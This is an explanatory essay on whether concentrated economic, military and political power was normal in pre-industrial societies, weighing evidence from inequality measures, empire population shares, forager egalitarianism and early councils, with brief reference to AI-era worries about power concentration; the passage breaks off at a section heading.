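# Was concentrated economic and military power the norm before the Industrial Revolution?

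## What the claim says and how concentration of power can be measured

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and spread to much of the world over the next two hundred years. In earlier farming societies, most people worked the land, and scholars disagree about how much say those people had over their own lives. One common view is that most people in most farming societies lived under a small armed elite that took what they produced. If so, the broad sharing of power that many countries have had since about 1800 is an exception in human history.

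Artificial intelligence has drawn new attention to the question. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls democracies "blips in history" and says their success in the twentieth century depended on technological conditions that may not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the possible effects of very fast progress in AI, warns of an intense concentration of power within and between countries. Such warnings are somewhat more plausible if concentrated power was once the norm.

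The sentence about the armed elite could mean several things, though, and someone can consistently accept one and reject another. It could mean that few people owned the land, that few commanded soldiers, or that few held office. It could be about villages or empires, and about kings or the whole class of landowners around them.

### Kinds of power, and who holds them

Concentration of power is the degree to which a few people can decide what happens to the many through wealth, force or office. Economic power is control over land, labour, goods and income. Military power is control over organised armed force. Political power is the authority of an office holder to make rules, judge disputes and levy taxes. In *The sources of social power*, the sociologist Michael Mann adds ideological power and traces all four from neolithic times to 1760.

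*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Mann's scheme to AI. It observes that people can convert one kind of power into another, as a businessman does when he backs a politician, but that the kinds remain surprisingly independent. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become rich or famous. In a farming society, the same lord might own the fields, lead the cavalry and sit as judge, so it hardly matters which kind of power a historian measures. The choice matters a good deal in a city where a merchant was rich but a prince commanded the guards.

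The answer also depends on whether one looks within a community, within a state or across the whole world. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* (Crema, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) points out that a farming hamlet may have little inequality of wealth, but that inequality may rise sharply when neighbouring towns and cities are included. In an extreme case, houses could be identical within each village but larger in some villages than in others, and a researcher who studied one village at a time would find no inequality. The paper compared house sizes in 58 regional groups of past settlements. In 42 of the groups, inequality across the region exceeded the average inequality within single settlements by more than chance would explain.

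Power looks less concentrated when measured across the whole world. Rome and Han China each governed tens of millions of people at the same time, but neither emperor could give orders in the other's territory. However few people held power inside each empire, nobody held power over all of humanity. Writers on AI often mean power at this global scale. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a small number of people with the power to make all of the important decisions about the future. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. nonplus describes the number as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model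 whose inputs are also gut estimates. Findings about medieval lords and their peasants can't be used to check it, because they concern power at a different scale.

Power can be concentrated in one ruler, or in a class of landowners, priests and warriors who hold it together and keep the ruler weak. In early modern Poland the nobles elected the king and could block his laws, while most of the peasants on their estates were serfs, who owed unpaid work and could not freely leave. Historians will conclude that Poles shared power if they measure checks on the king, but nearly the opposite if they measure what a serf could refuse.

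Archaeologists often place governments on a scale from concentrated to shared power. *Assessing Classic Maya multi-scalar household inequality in southern Belize* treats power as concentrated when a single individual, a kin group or a small cabal holds it, so a king and a closed oligarchy fall at the same end of the scale. *Burying power*, a study of an early farmers' grave in Jordan, contrasts leaders who rely on the support of their own group with leaders who build personal networks and rule autocratically. The study calls this contrast a strong simplification. Healers, ritual specialists and wealthy families could all have power in a community without leading it.

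### When the pre-industrial period began and ended

For most of their existence, humans lived in small bands that hunted and gathered their food. Farming began around 10,000 BCE in the Near East and later, independently, in several other regions. The first states, with officials, taxes and a claim to rule a territory, appeared around 3000 BCE in Mesopotamia and Egypt. Large empires followed, among them Persia, Rome and Han China, and industrialisation took hold from about 1800. People therefore farmed for some seven thousand years before the first states, and lived with states for nearly five thousand more before industrialisation. A claim about "farming societies" covers both periods, while a claim about forms of government usually covers only the later one.

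The pre-industrial period has no single end date. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011), a study of incomes in 28 past societies, stops at the end of the Napoleonic wars for countries that later became rich and at the early twentieth century for the rest, except that it includes India in 1947. The first volume of Mann's history ends in 1760. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *Slouching Tweetstorm*, puts the break at 1870, because before then the economy changed too slowly to transform people's lives within a century.

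The late dates make some cases hard to interpret. Kenya in 1927 is one of the 28 societies. Most Kenyans were farmers or herders, but an industrial power with railways and machine guns governed them. High inequality there is weak evidence about inequality in farming societies without outside rule.

### Income, subsistence and surplus

Economic power is the easiest kind to measure, usually with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Crema and colleagues define it as the average difference between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean.

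Take five people who together have 100 sacks of grain a year. Four of them have 10 sacks each and the fifth has 60, so the mean is 20. Five people make ten pairs. In six of the pairs both people have 10 sacks and the difference is zero; in the other four the difference is 50. The differences add up to 200, which makes an average of 20. Dividing by the mean gives 1, and halving that gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5. If each person had 20 sacks the result would be 0, and if one person had all 100 it would be 1. (Some versions of the formula also count each person's zero difference from himself. That lowers the figure to 0.4 in a group of five and makes no visible difference in a population of thousands.)

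Suppose each of the five needs 10 sacks a year to live and raise the next generation. This is subsistence, the lowest income at which a population can maintain its numbers. The group needs 50 sacks and produces 100, so its surplus is 50, and the fifth person has taken all of it. He cannot take more for long, because the people who grow his grain would begin to die out.

Poverty therefore limits how unequal a society can be. Milanovic and colleagues imagine a society of 100 people with a subsistence income of 10 each and a total income of 1,050. If one man takes the entire surplus, he has 60, and the Gini coefficient is only 0.047. If total income rises to 2,000, he can have 1,010 while the other 99 still have 10 each, and the coefficient rises to 0.495. A very poor society may have a low Gini coefficient even when its elite takes everything it can, so they compare actual inequality with the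 highest level possible at each average income, which they call the inequality possibility frontier.

The subsistence level is an estimate, and the size of the surplus depends on it. Milanovic and colleagues set it at 300 dollars a year in 1990 prices, adjusted for differences in what money buys across countries. The economist Angus Maddison, whose income figures they use, assumed 400 dollars, which covers somewhat more than bodily needs. In a society with an average income of 600 dollars, the surplus is half of all income on the lower figure and a third on the higher one. Families can live below subsistence for a time by borrowing or selling what they own. Elites may also take less than the full surplus because of the risk of revolt and the cost of policing.

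### Scoring governments

Income is a poor measure of military and political power. A ruler may be able to seize any subject's farm even if all the farms are similar. Researchers who want to compare political power have therefore had to build scores for it.

One such score goes back to Ross, who used ethnographers' reports to code 42 features of political life in 90 societies. Murray, Schaller and Suedfeld's *Pathogens and Politics* uses 12 of these features as a scale of concentrated political power. They include whether people can remove a bad leader, how widely adults take part in community decisions, how common police and tax collectors are, and how much tax people pay to the local community. The scale therefore measures both a government's power over people and their control over it. Most modern democracies have removable leaders and efficient tax collectors, so they would look democratic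 on some items and authoritarian on others.

In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) used ruins as well as texts to score 40 cases from 31 political units, using 27 indicators. A palace more than five times the size of an average house counts towards concentrated power, as do a walled central precinct, monuments to the ruler and inherited rule, while a council hall counts against it. They contrast the council house in Athens with the central acropolis of the Maya city of Tikal, which contained several throne rooms. They also score inclusion, the extent to which ordinary people could take part in decisions or influence them. A large open plaza counts towards inclusion.

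The scores for concentration and inclusion tend to go together, but each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (R² = 0.514). Polish nobles, for example, shared power among themselves but excluded the peasants. Feinman and colleagues add the two scores into one index of autocracy, which hides some of the difference between them.

Several of their indicators also rely heavily on inferences from architecture. A rectangular meeting room is scored as autocratic and a round one as collective. A plaza shows that a crowd could gather, but not whether anyone listened to it. The researchers chose cases for which they had data and expertise, mostly in Europe, Asia and North America, and coded the cases themselves. The share of collective governments among the 40 therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of their share in the past as a whole.

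### Counting societies and counting people

Even if every society were scored perfectly, the result would depend on whether we counted societies or people. If there were ten republics with 10,000 inhabitants each and one empire with 10 million, 91% of the societies would be republics, but 99% of the people would live under the emperor. Counting societies makes sense when asking what kinds of government human beings have managed to build. But the claim about the small armed elite is about how most people lived, so it should be tested by counting people.

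Most of the data sets count societies, whatever their size. The Seshat databank, a large collection of historical and archaeological data used in *Rise of the war machines*, treats any independent political unit as one polity, from an autonomous village to an empire. When Milanovic and colleagues average inequality over their 28 societies, Holland in 1561, with an estimated 376,000 people, counts as much as China in 1880, with 350 million or more. Weighting by population would let a handful of empires determine the result, and the population figures for ancient empires are rough. Counting societies can also ignore how long they lasted, so a league of towns that survived five centuries and a conqueror's realm that survived one may each appear as a single case.

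### The evidence that survives

Tax lists and censuses are the most direct evidence of incomes. The data for Tuscany in 1427 cover almost 10,000 households. But officials drew up such lists to raise money, so households had reason to hide what they owned. People with exemptions, often nobles or clergy, may be missing.

Few places have anything so detailed. Milanovic and colleagues rely on social tables for 18 of their 28 societies. These tables list the classes of a society with the size and average income of each. Gregory King's table for England and Wales in 1688 has 31 classes, while the table for China in 1880 has three. Because a social table assigns everyone in a class the same income, it tends to understate inequality, especially when it lists few classes. Milanovic and colleagues expect the understatement to be small because observers would list only a few classes where society really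 was divided into a few. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how people made the tables.

The sizes of surviving houses can be used to estimate inequality in places that left no written records. But excavators have tended to choose large sites and large houses, and Crema and colleagues warn that this can inflate the estimates. Small random samples tend to underestimate inequality because they usually miss the few very large houses. The link between house size and wealth may also differ between a crowded city and a country town.

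Skeletons preserve traces of childhood hunger and disease, and researchers use heights and ages at death to compare rich and poor. Milanovic and colleagues note that these measures do not always follow income inequality closely. Communities may also have buried infants, slaves or outcasts elsewhere, so a cemetery may not represent the whole population. Grave goods show what the mourners wanted to display, which could be more or less than the dead person owned.

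Chroniclers wrote mostly for courts, temples and monasteries, and mostly about kings and battles. A king's boast that the whole land obeyed him is poor evidence that it did. A village assembly that settled its affairs by talking left little evidence of how it governed. Researchers often exclude societies without writing because they left no chronicles, as the archaeologist Sarah Barber, one of Feinman's co-authors, explains in the University of Central Florida's *New study explores how governance has evolved across history*. Since many scribes worked for governments that collected taxes, the written record overrepresents societies with such governments.

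### The three positions

Some writers hold that concentrated power was normal in farming societies, and that the broad sharing of power since about 1800 is the exception. Others hold that pre-modern government varied widely. The political scientist David Stasavage, quoted by the Field Museum (2026), concludes that "both democracy and autocracy were widespread in the ancient world". Still others distinguish despotic power, which is what rulers may do without consulting anyone, from infrastructural power, which is a state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. They hold that pre-modern rulers had so little infrastructural power that they were weak compared with any modern state.

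## The case that concentrated power was normal

### Five thousand years of states

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel predicts that democracy will probably recede over the next several centuries. He bases this mainly on history. States have existed for about five thousand years, and he holds that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries.

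He compares them with what he calls a proper democracy, where a large share of the people can vote, voters choose the most important leaders at least indirectly, and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally. Uruk in Mesopotamia, which he treats as the first state, seems to have been nothing like this. The most common theory is that a small class of priests ruled it. Small bowls are the most common find around Uruk, and many archaeologists suspect they held grain rations for forced labourers. Monarchy appeared a little later, spread across the Near East and lasted for thousands of years.

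Garfinkel accepts that some small states were more democratic. A few Greek cities came close to proper democracy for a couple of hundred years. But states with democratic elements tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states, so he thinks any long-run trend was towards dictatorship. In his view, no sensible person a thousand years ago would have predicted the recent rise of democracy.

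Rome loosely fits this pattern. In *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*, which compares the Roman and early Chinese empires, Walter Scheidel (2007) describes a republic that a few aristocratic families ran, with tightly controlled participation by ordinary citizens. As Rome expanded, its army became more professional and the aristocrats lost control of its commanders. By the end of the first century BCE, Rome was a military monarchy. But Rome had made most of its conquests as a republic, so collective rule survived about two centuries of overseas expansion before it failed.

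A state can also fail Garfinkel's test without being a dictatorship, as Poland did when its nobles could block the king. David Stasavage uses the term "early democracy" for rule in which a leader needs the consent of a council or assembly. Garfinkel grants in a footnote that early democracies were not extremely rare before modern times, especially where states were small and weak. That is a large concession, because such a leader is not a dictator in the ordinary sense. Garfinkel also warns that he hasn't read much about democracy. His claim is safest if narrowed to say that before about 1800, almost no state let a large share of its people choose its leaders. Even in Athens, only about 10 to 20% of the residents were citizens, according to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on democracy and military technology.

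### Democracy as an American accident

Garfinkel finds it plausible that industrialisation helped democracy spread, but the economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Are political freedoms a fluke?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that through most of history, denser and more developed economies had less political freedom. Industrialisation made economies even denser and more developed, so the historical pattern gave little reason to expect it to make people freer.

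Hanson draws on *Bounding Power*, in which the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that the United States was the first to combine republican government with the size of an empire, by joining its states in a federal union. It did so just before the Industrial Revolution, which sharply raised the size a state needed to survive among hostile rivals. Other republics were too small to last except as American allies. By the Second World War, only a handful of democracies remained in north-western Europe. Germany overran some and could have conquered the neutral ones later, and Deudney credits the survival of the rest to American aid and Hitler's poor strategy. After the war, democracies again depended on American power, this time against communist Russia and China. Deudney concludes that without American power, there would probably have been no democracies left by the end of the twentieth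 century.

Hanson then imagines a world without the American continents. Nobody would have had a large new territory to try out a new form of government. Empires with more traditional governments would have won most of the big wars and would mostly run the world today. If that is right, industry did not make political freedom inevitable, and Hanson thinks such freedom is less likely to last far into the future.

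But Deudney's history is about how democracies survived attack, and Hanson needs a claim about what would have happened inside the victorious empires. Those empires would still have industrialised. If industry creates pressure for democracy, they would have faced that pressure too, and Hanson gives no reason to think they would have resisted it for long. His imagined world can't settle whether industry favours democracy, because he has to assume an answer to describe it.

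The argument weakens one reason for confidence in democracy, which is the number of democratic countries. If most of them survived because one country was powerful, they are much weaker evidence that democracy is robust than dozens of separate successes would be.

### Hierarchy after the start of farming

Garfinkel and Hanson write mostly about states. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, goes back further. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, he judges that farming made life worse for the average person, partly because it led to more slavery and put more people under formal hierarchy, by which he means that one leader has inordinate power over the others.

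He starts from a rough distinction that anthropologists make between two kinds of foraging society. Some foragers move around, have few differences of rank and follow leaders only for particular tasks. The Shoshone of western North America, for instance, had "rabbit bosses", who led the hunt but had no authority in the rest of life. Other foragers stay in one place and have ranks, hereditary wealth or even slaves, as on the Northwest Coast of North America. One explanation is that people who keep moving can't accumulate much property. (Karnofsky warns against idealising the mobile bands, where relations between men and women appear to have been bad.)

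Farming let many more people stay in one place. On Karnofsky's assumptions, the share of humanity living in mobile, egalitarian bands fell from 75% to 30% between 10,000 and 7,000 BCE. The 75% is the midpoint of his guess that between 50% and 100% of people lived this way before farming began. The data he cites put the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BCE and about 10 million in 7,000 BCE. He assumes that farming societies accounted for all of this growth, so the number of people in egalitarian bands stayed at 3 million.

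The guess about foragers hardly affects this result. Starting from 50% or 100% would give a share of 20% or 40% in 7,000 BCE, and most people would live in unequal societies either way. The result depends much more on whether early farmers had the hierarchy that Karnofsky attributes to them. He says that scholars tend to class farming societies with the settled, unequal ones, and that farming societies had most of the features that go with inequality among foragers. He adds that nearly all very early states had slavery and that every state has formal hierarchy by definition. But for the farming villages of the seven thousand years before the first states, he relies on analogy, which could easily fail for a hamlet of a few dozen farmers with no chief.

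Karnofsky couldn't find a systematic study of how many early people lived in each kind of society, and he calls the estimates of how many people were slaves at different times very rough. He can easily imagine changing his mind. He writes in his summary table that freedom probably declined with the rise of farming, and that the trend between then and industrialisation is mostly unclear.

### The argument step by step

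Together, these writers' claims make the following argument. Some premises are about how common something was, and others are about causes.

1. For about five thousand years, nearly all states were dictatorships (frequency).
2. Most people in farming societies lived under formal hierarchy (frequency).
3. States with democratic elements usually lost them as they grew or came under larger states (frequency, with a hint that size was the cause).
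4. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries (frequency).
5. Social trends that have lasted a couple of centuries often reverse (frequency).
6. Democracy became common because of unusual conditions, such as industrialisation or American power (cause).
7. Those conditions may not last (cause).

Conclusion: concentrated power was normal before industrialisation, and the broad sharing of power since then is an exception that may well end.

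The first half of the conclusion describes the past and doesn't depend on any premise about causes. The second half is a forecast, so it requires either evidence that such trends often reverse or an account of what made democracy common and why that might change. Someone can therefore accept the history and reject the forecast. Moritz von Knebel makes both claims in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), calling democratic government novel and exceptional and adding that the conditions behind it may not hold.

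### How many people lived in empires

Garfinkel counts states, but counting people should make his case stronger, since the largest states were empires ruled by monarchs. Scheidel estimates that two thousand years ago perhaps half of all humans lived under Rome or Han China. He adds that no two governments have ruled so large a share since (*Stanford Ancient Chinese and Mediterranean Empires Comparative History Project*, 2005).

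The figures behind this estimate vary widely in quality. The Han census of 2 CE recorded 59.6 million people. Scheidel roughly estimates Rome's population at 65 to 75 million in the middle of the second century. Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025) put each empire at 60 to 70 million at its peak. But estimates of the world's population in the first two centuries CE range from 170 to 330 million. If the two empires together had 125 to 135 million people, their share was between 38% and 79%, so even at the low end two emperors ruled more than a third of humanity. The top of that range is too high, because an estimate of 170 million for the world probably includes lower figures for the empires.

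Scheidel makes larger claims in *The Great Leveler*, his 2017 book on the history of inequality. David Wengrow quotes them in *Beyond kingdoms and empires* to attack them. Adding the Parthian empire in Iran and the Kushan empire in Central and South Asia raises the share to between two-thirds and three-quarters. For later dates, the table below uses Vivid Maps' *Largest empires by the percentage of the global population*. Readers should treat this popular list with caution because it dates the Roman Empire to 1500.

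| Date | States | Estimated share of humanity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1500 BCE | All states together | Up to half | Scheidel, in Wengrow |
| About 1 CE | Rome and Han China | Perhaps half | Scheidel |
| About 1 CE | Rome, Han China, Parthia and the Kushans | Two-thirds to three-quarters | Scheidel, in Wengrow |
| 1100 | Northern Song China | 33% | Vivid Maps |
| 1290 | Mongol Empire | 31% | Vivid Maps |
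| 1600 | Ming China | 28% | Vivid Maps |
| 1800 | Qing China | 37% | Vivid Maps |

Hanson quotes a description of early kingdoms and empires as islands of hierarchy in much larger territories where people avoided fixed authority. A large share of humanity could still have lived under these states. Scheidel thinks that in 1500 BCE states covered perhaps 1% of the earth's land, excluding Antarctica, but claimed up to half of its people.

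All these percentages depend on how many people lived outside the empires, which nobody knows. The archaeologist Wengrow traced Scheidel's larger claims to a single source, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined that atlas in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* and concluded that its figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), the ancient historian Bret Devereaux says such books mostly lack a sound basis, and complains that social scientists use their figures without the regional knowledge to judge them.

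The share of humanity that lived under the Persian Empire is much less certain than the popular figure of 44% suggests. That figure, for about 480 BCE, assumes 49.4 million people out of 112.4 million. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Achaemenid Empire* mocks it. The specialist who wrote the piece had spent months hoping to estimate the empire's population to within a factor of two or three. If the true population could be anywhere from half to double 49.4 million, and the figure for the rest of the world were exactly right, the share could be anything from 28% to 61%.

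Wengrow argues that the atlas leaves out many people who lived outside empires. Archaeologists using airborne lasers have found roads, terraces and planned settlements across Amazonia, which had no empire before the European conquest. The atlas treats the region as thinly populated. Archaeologists also now believe that 10 to 15 million people lived in the Maya lowlands in 500 CE, while the atlas gives 2 million for all of Mexico.

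Corrections like these would have to be very large to put most people outside the four empires. If the empires held two-thirds of humanity, the population outside them would have to double to bring the empires' share down to half. If they held three-quarters, it would have to triple. Some of the missing people, including the Maya, also lived under kings. Adding millions of Maya would reduce the share of humanity living in big empires but do little to raise the share living under shared government. Amazonia is better evidence for Wengrow's side.

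A high share at one date is also weak evidence about other centuries. Wengrow is therefore wrong to infer that if three-quarters of humanity lived in four empires at the start of the Common Era, most people who ever existed must have lived under imperial rule. Scheidel calculates that one state controlled the core of China for only 42% of the past 2,220 years. For the lands that Rome held in 14 CE, the figure is about 18%, and no state has ruled all of them in the last sixteen centuries. Random Lives' *What was the biggest state?* proposes a better measure, the total number of years that people spent under each government. An empire with 100 million subjects for ten years would count for 1 billion person-years, while one with 50 million for three centuries would count for 15 billion.

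When an empire broke up, however, its former subjects usually came under a warlord or a king rather than a republic. The share of people living in the biggest empires therefore leaves out many who lived under monarchs in smaller states. It is also a poor measure of what the emperor himself could do. *The Problem(s) of Empire* (Carlos Noreña, 2025) explains that nearly all pre-modern empires left daily administration to local elites, who in Rome's case were wealthy landowners in the provinces. A peasant in Roman Gaul might have had much more to fear from the local landowner than from the emperor. Power over that peasant was still concentrated, but it was held by a class of landowners as well as by the emperor.

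Most people around 1 CE therefore probably lived under monarchs, although the exact percentages are unreliable. The evidence for the other four thousand years or so is thinner.

### Whether a long record predicts a reversal

Garfinkel supports his forecast with examples of trends that lasted about two centuries and then ended, including Greek democracy and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. Witch-hunting took off in the sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth. He also cites trends that lasted much longer, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states.

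A reader, MichaelA, commented on the essay that these examples don't show how often such trends reverse. He thought Garfinkel had made a good case that democracy was rare, but had said only that reversals happen often, which could be true if 5% of a very large number of trends had reversed. MichaelA suggested that someone list trends and count how many reversed, and that forecasts stay closer to 50% until then.

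Democracy can be durable even though it has been rare. It was common in only one of the 25 two-century periods in the past five thousand years, but governments persist from one period to the next, so its chance of being common in the next period isn't simply 1 in 25. It is more useful to ask how often democracy disappears after becoming common worldwide. That spread has happened only once, and democracy has not disappeared since. Greek democracy ended, but it had spread to only some of the cities in one region.

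Garfinkel welcomed the idea of a list. He proposed taking a few well-documented times and places and recording every trend that historians thought worth mentioning. For religion in the late Roman Empire, the list would include the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which died out, as well as Christianity. He warned that records of older periods may omit short-lived trends, which would make trends look more durable than they were. This matters less for democracy, because the relevant comparison is with trends that had already lasted two hundred years.

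He had given an 80% chance that the share of people living under proper democracy will be substantially lower in a thousand years, provided that people still exist and largely govern themselves. He also cut this to 65%, partly because of the comments. But he gave about a 70% chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than in 2021.

Another commenter asked why the count should begin with states. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm holds that until about twelve thousand years ago humans were basically egalitarian and everyone in a band took part in its decisions. Dictatorship is the recent exception if the count includes those bands, while democracy is fairly common if it includes only industrial states. Counting people instead of years gives the foragers less weight, because there were so few of them, but it doesn't show whether a modern country is more like ancient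 Egypt or modern France.

The pace of change raises a similar difficulty. Economies and technologies change much faster now than they did before 1800, so surviving two modern centuries may be stronger evidence that a political trend is durable than surviving two ancient ones. But if change stays fast, the trend will also face more disruption over the next two centuries. Garfinkel thinks these two effects may cancel out.

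How often something happened in the past is most useful for prediction when we know little about its causes, or when those causes are still at work. Otherwise, it can be weak evidence. For example, Karnofsky finds no sign that child mortality improved between about 400 BCE and the industrial era. Hardly anyone thinks this record makes a return to the old death rates likely, because we know that vaccines, clean water and better food brought them down, and we expect to keep those things.

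We know much less about why democracy spread. If it was mostly a cultural wave, Garfinkel expects the world to drift back towards its historical norm. If economic conditions caused it, the forecast depends on whether those conditions last, and he worries that automation could end them. If Deudney is right, the forecast depends on the future of American power, and ancient Egypt provides very little evidence about that.

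## The case that pre-modern power varied and was often shared

Garfinkel starts his count with the first states, when some people already had palaces, scribes and soldiers. Writers who see more variety in the past usually start with foragers, many of whom worked hard to stop anyone from ruling them.

### How foragers restrain would-be rulers

In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Christopher Boehm argues that humans easily form hierarchies, as the African great apes do, but that among mobile foragers the weak jointly dominate the strong. A strong man could bully any one of his neighbours but not all of them at once, so they unite to restrain him. Boehm had named this arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy" in an earlier article, *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993).

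The group usually starts with gossip and criticism and turns to harsher measures, such as ridicule or disobedience, if these fail. The !Kung of the Kalahari may call a man who acts superior "Big Chief", and when a would-be chief among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they let him see that they found it funny. The Arapaho of North America let one discredited leader keep his title but ignored him whenever he tried to assert himself. A band can also stop speaking to an offender, expel him or move away from him, as Geronimo's Apache followers did when his campaigns became almost suicidal.

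The last resort is killing. Inuit bands killed men who had murdered repeatedly, and often chose a relative of the offender to do it, so that nobody would have to avenge him. Hunting weapons make killing fairly easy, since a Hadza hunter can ambush even a very strong man or kill him in his sleep. Still, bullies sometimes get their way for a while. In a colony of Inuit outcasts, one man took two other men's wives and forbade one of the husbands even to speak to his wife, until one of his victims and another man killed him.

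Boehm surveyed hundreds of societies, but because reports on the subject are scarce, he used any source with useful information rather than a proper sample. His survey is good evidence that these methods exist on several continents and weaker evidence about how often they succeed. The equality he describes is mainly among adult men. He also assumes that mobile foragers thousands of years ago behaved much like recent ones, which nobody can check directly.

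Foragers who settled down were often less equal, like the slave-owning peoples of the Northwest Coast whom Karnofsky mentions. Chiefs of one of these peoples, the Kwakiutl, regularly took up to half of the catch, according to the anthropologist Franz Boas (cited in David Stasavage's 2020 book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*). But the Yokuts of California were also largely settled, and when one of their hereditary chiefs made unfair decisions, they ignored him and turned to another chief. Settling down seems to have made hierarchy easier to establish, but not inevitable.

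The survey is also relevant to early farming villages, for which Karnofsky had to rely on analogy. Boehm included tribal farmers and herders and found that many of them resisted bossy leaders too. He dates the spread of chiefdoms to about five thousand years ago, long after farming began. If he is right, many of the people Karnofsky places under a formal hierarchy in 7,000 BCE may have lived in villages without one.

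### Large settlements without palaces

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that neither farming nor cities committed people to one form of government, and that people often knew several ways of organising themselves and moved between them. Some peoples of the North American plains gave a few men police powers during the great bison hunts and took them away when the hunts ended. Graeber and Wengrow also argue that farming spread too slowly to have forced a new social order on anyone. In the Near East, about three thousand years passed between the first cultivation of wild cereals and their full domestication.

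One of Graeber and Wengrow's main cases is a group of very large settlements that farmers built in what is now Ukraine between about 4100 and 3300 BCE. The largest, Taljanky, covered about 300 hectares and had more than a thousand houses. The houses stood in rings around an open centre, and archaeologists have found no palace or central storehouse. Graeber and Wengrow suggest that neighbours coordinated among themselves. They compare the settlements to a Basque village whose households think of themselves as a circle and pass duties from one to the next.

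Archaeologists disagree about whether these places were cities. John Chapman, who co-directed excavations at Nebelivka, another of the settlements, has argued that far fewer people lived there all year than the number of houses suggests, and that many may have come only for seasonal gatherings. People can do without rulers much more easily at a month-long gathering than in a permanent town of 10,000. Similar houses also reveal little about who settled disputes or decided when to go to war.

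Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, was a city of perhaps 100,000 people. In the first centuries CE, its inhabitants built enormous pyramids and sacrificed many people at one of them. Around 300 CE they damaged that pyramid, stopped building new ones and put up some 2,000 stone apartment compounds, which housed most of the population in reasonable comfort. Graeber and Wengrow interpret this as a turn from one-man rule towards collective government.

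However, Teotihuacan may have had a king after this supposed change. Maya inscriptions describe the arrival of powerful strangers at Tikal in 378 CE and name a ruler, now called Spearthrower Owl, whom many specialists identify as king of Teotihuacan. The city's artists rarely portrayed named individuals, but that could have been an artistic convention. A strong ruler could also have ordered the apartments built. Stasavage notes that archaeologists don't know exactly how the city was governed, though those who have compared its houses with houses at other ancient sites believe it was not an autocracy.

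Both cases make it harder to claim that large settlements always had kings, since kings elsewhere usually left more obvious traces. But the cases are few and were chosen because they are unusual, so they can't show how often people lived this way.

### When rulers needed consent

Stasavage offers a theory of when early democracy arose and tests it on a broader sample. His examples include the Huron of the Great Lakes, who had a council in every village and a central council. In 1519, Hernán Cortés compared the Mexican state of Tlaxcala to Venice, Genoa and Pisa because it had no supreme ruler.

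The theory starts with a ruler who wants revenue but can't see what people produce. He loses income if he asks for too little, but people may revolt or leave if he asks for too much. The villagers know how good the harvest was, but have a reason to understate it. Stasavage thinks a council can overcome this problem if the ruler and his subjects share some interest, such as defence against a common enemy, because then both sides gain from agreeing on what people can afford. The council members can also help collect the tax, which matters to a ruler without officials of his own.

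How much a ruler must concede depends on how much he and his subjects need each other. People have a strong bargaining position if they can easily move elsewhere or if he needs them in his wars. A ruler with his own bureaucracy is in a much better position, because officials who can write, survey fields and classify soils can tell him what the land yields, so he no longer needs a council to find out. The kings of the Azande in Central Africa appointed their provincial governors, often their own sons, and did not have to consult anyone.

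To test this, Stasavage uses the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, in which anthropologists coded the customs of 186 societies. In 6% of them, nobody governed anything larger than a household. Another 38% had only local government, and slightly more than half had a central government above the local communities. Councils existed in a little over half of the cases at the local level but in only a third at the central level. By one estimate, two-thirds of the local councils had broad participation, which would mean that ordinary people took part in a council in roughly a third of local communities.

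Stasavage then asked whether councils were more common where harvests were harder to judge from a distance. Two economists had calculated the most calories that farmers could grow, without irrigation or fertiliser, on each patch of land about ten kilometres across, and Stasavage measured how much this figure varied among neighbouring patches. Societies with councils tended to live where the figure varied more. The difference almost disappeared among societies with bureaucrats, as one would expect if officials could supply the information that councils supplied elsewhere.

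The evidence that the ability to leave encouraged shared power is more mixed. Among 172 Native American groups in western North America, councils were most common at between 0.2 and 1 person per square mile. They became rarer as density rose, and no group with more than 25 people per square mile had one. Stasavage attributes this to people in crowded areas having nowhere to go. But 25 people per square mile is the density of modern Nebraska, and Athens had an assembly at roughly ten times that density, so density is at best a crude measure of whether people could leave.

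A comparison of two river plains fits the theory better. According to the blog post *The Origins of States*, Schönholzer and François found that inequality and organised conflict followed soon after farming on the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, where people had few places to go. In the wetter middle Ganges valley, where people could easily move away, these changes took another 3,000 years.

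Stasavage's sample is an imperfect guide to the pre-industrial world because most of the descriptions date from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when European empires had reached many of these societies. Stasavage checked whether the councils could be European imports and found that societies with more foreign words in their languages were no more likely to have councils. That makes it less likely that the councils were copied from Europe, but colonial rule could have changed local government without changing the language much.

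The other problem is what counts as democracy. In *Origins of early democracy*, a 2025 conference paper, the political scientist Federica Carugati objects that Stasavage's data count any society with a council as democratic, so a meeting of six noblemen counts as much as an assembly of every adult. Stasavage defends the broad definition by arguing that many societies mixed the two, with chiefs who met centrally and then had to face a council at home. This defense is reasonable for the Huron, but less so where the nobles answered to nobody below them. Carugati has assembled a new data set of communities with collective government to test his theory again.

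### Scoring ancient states

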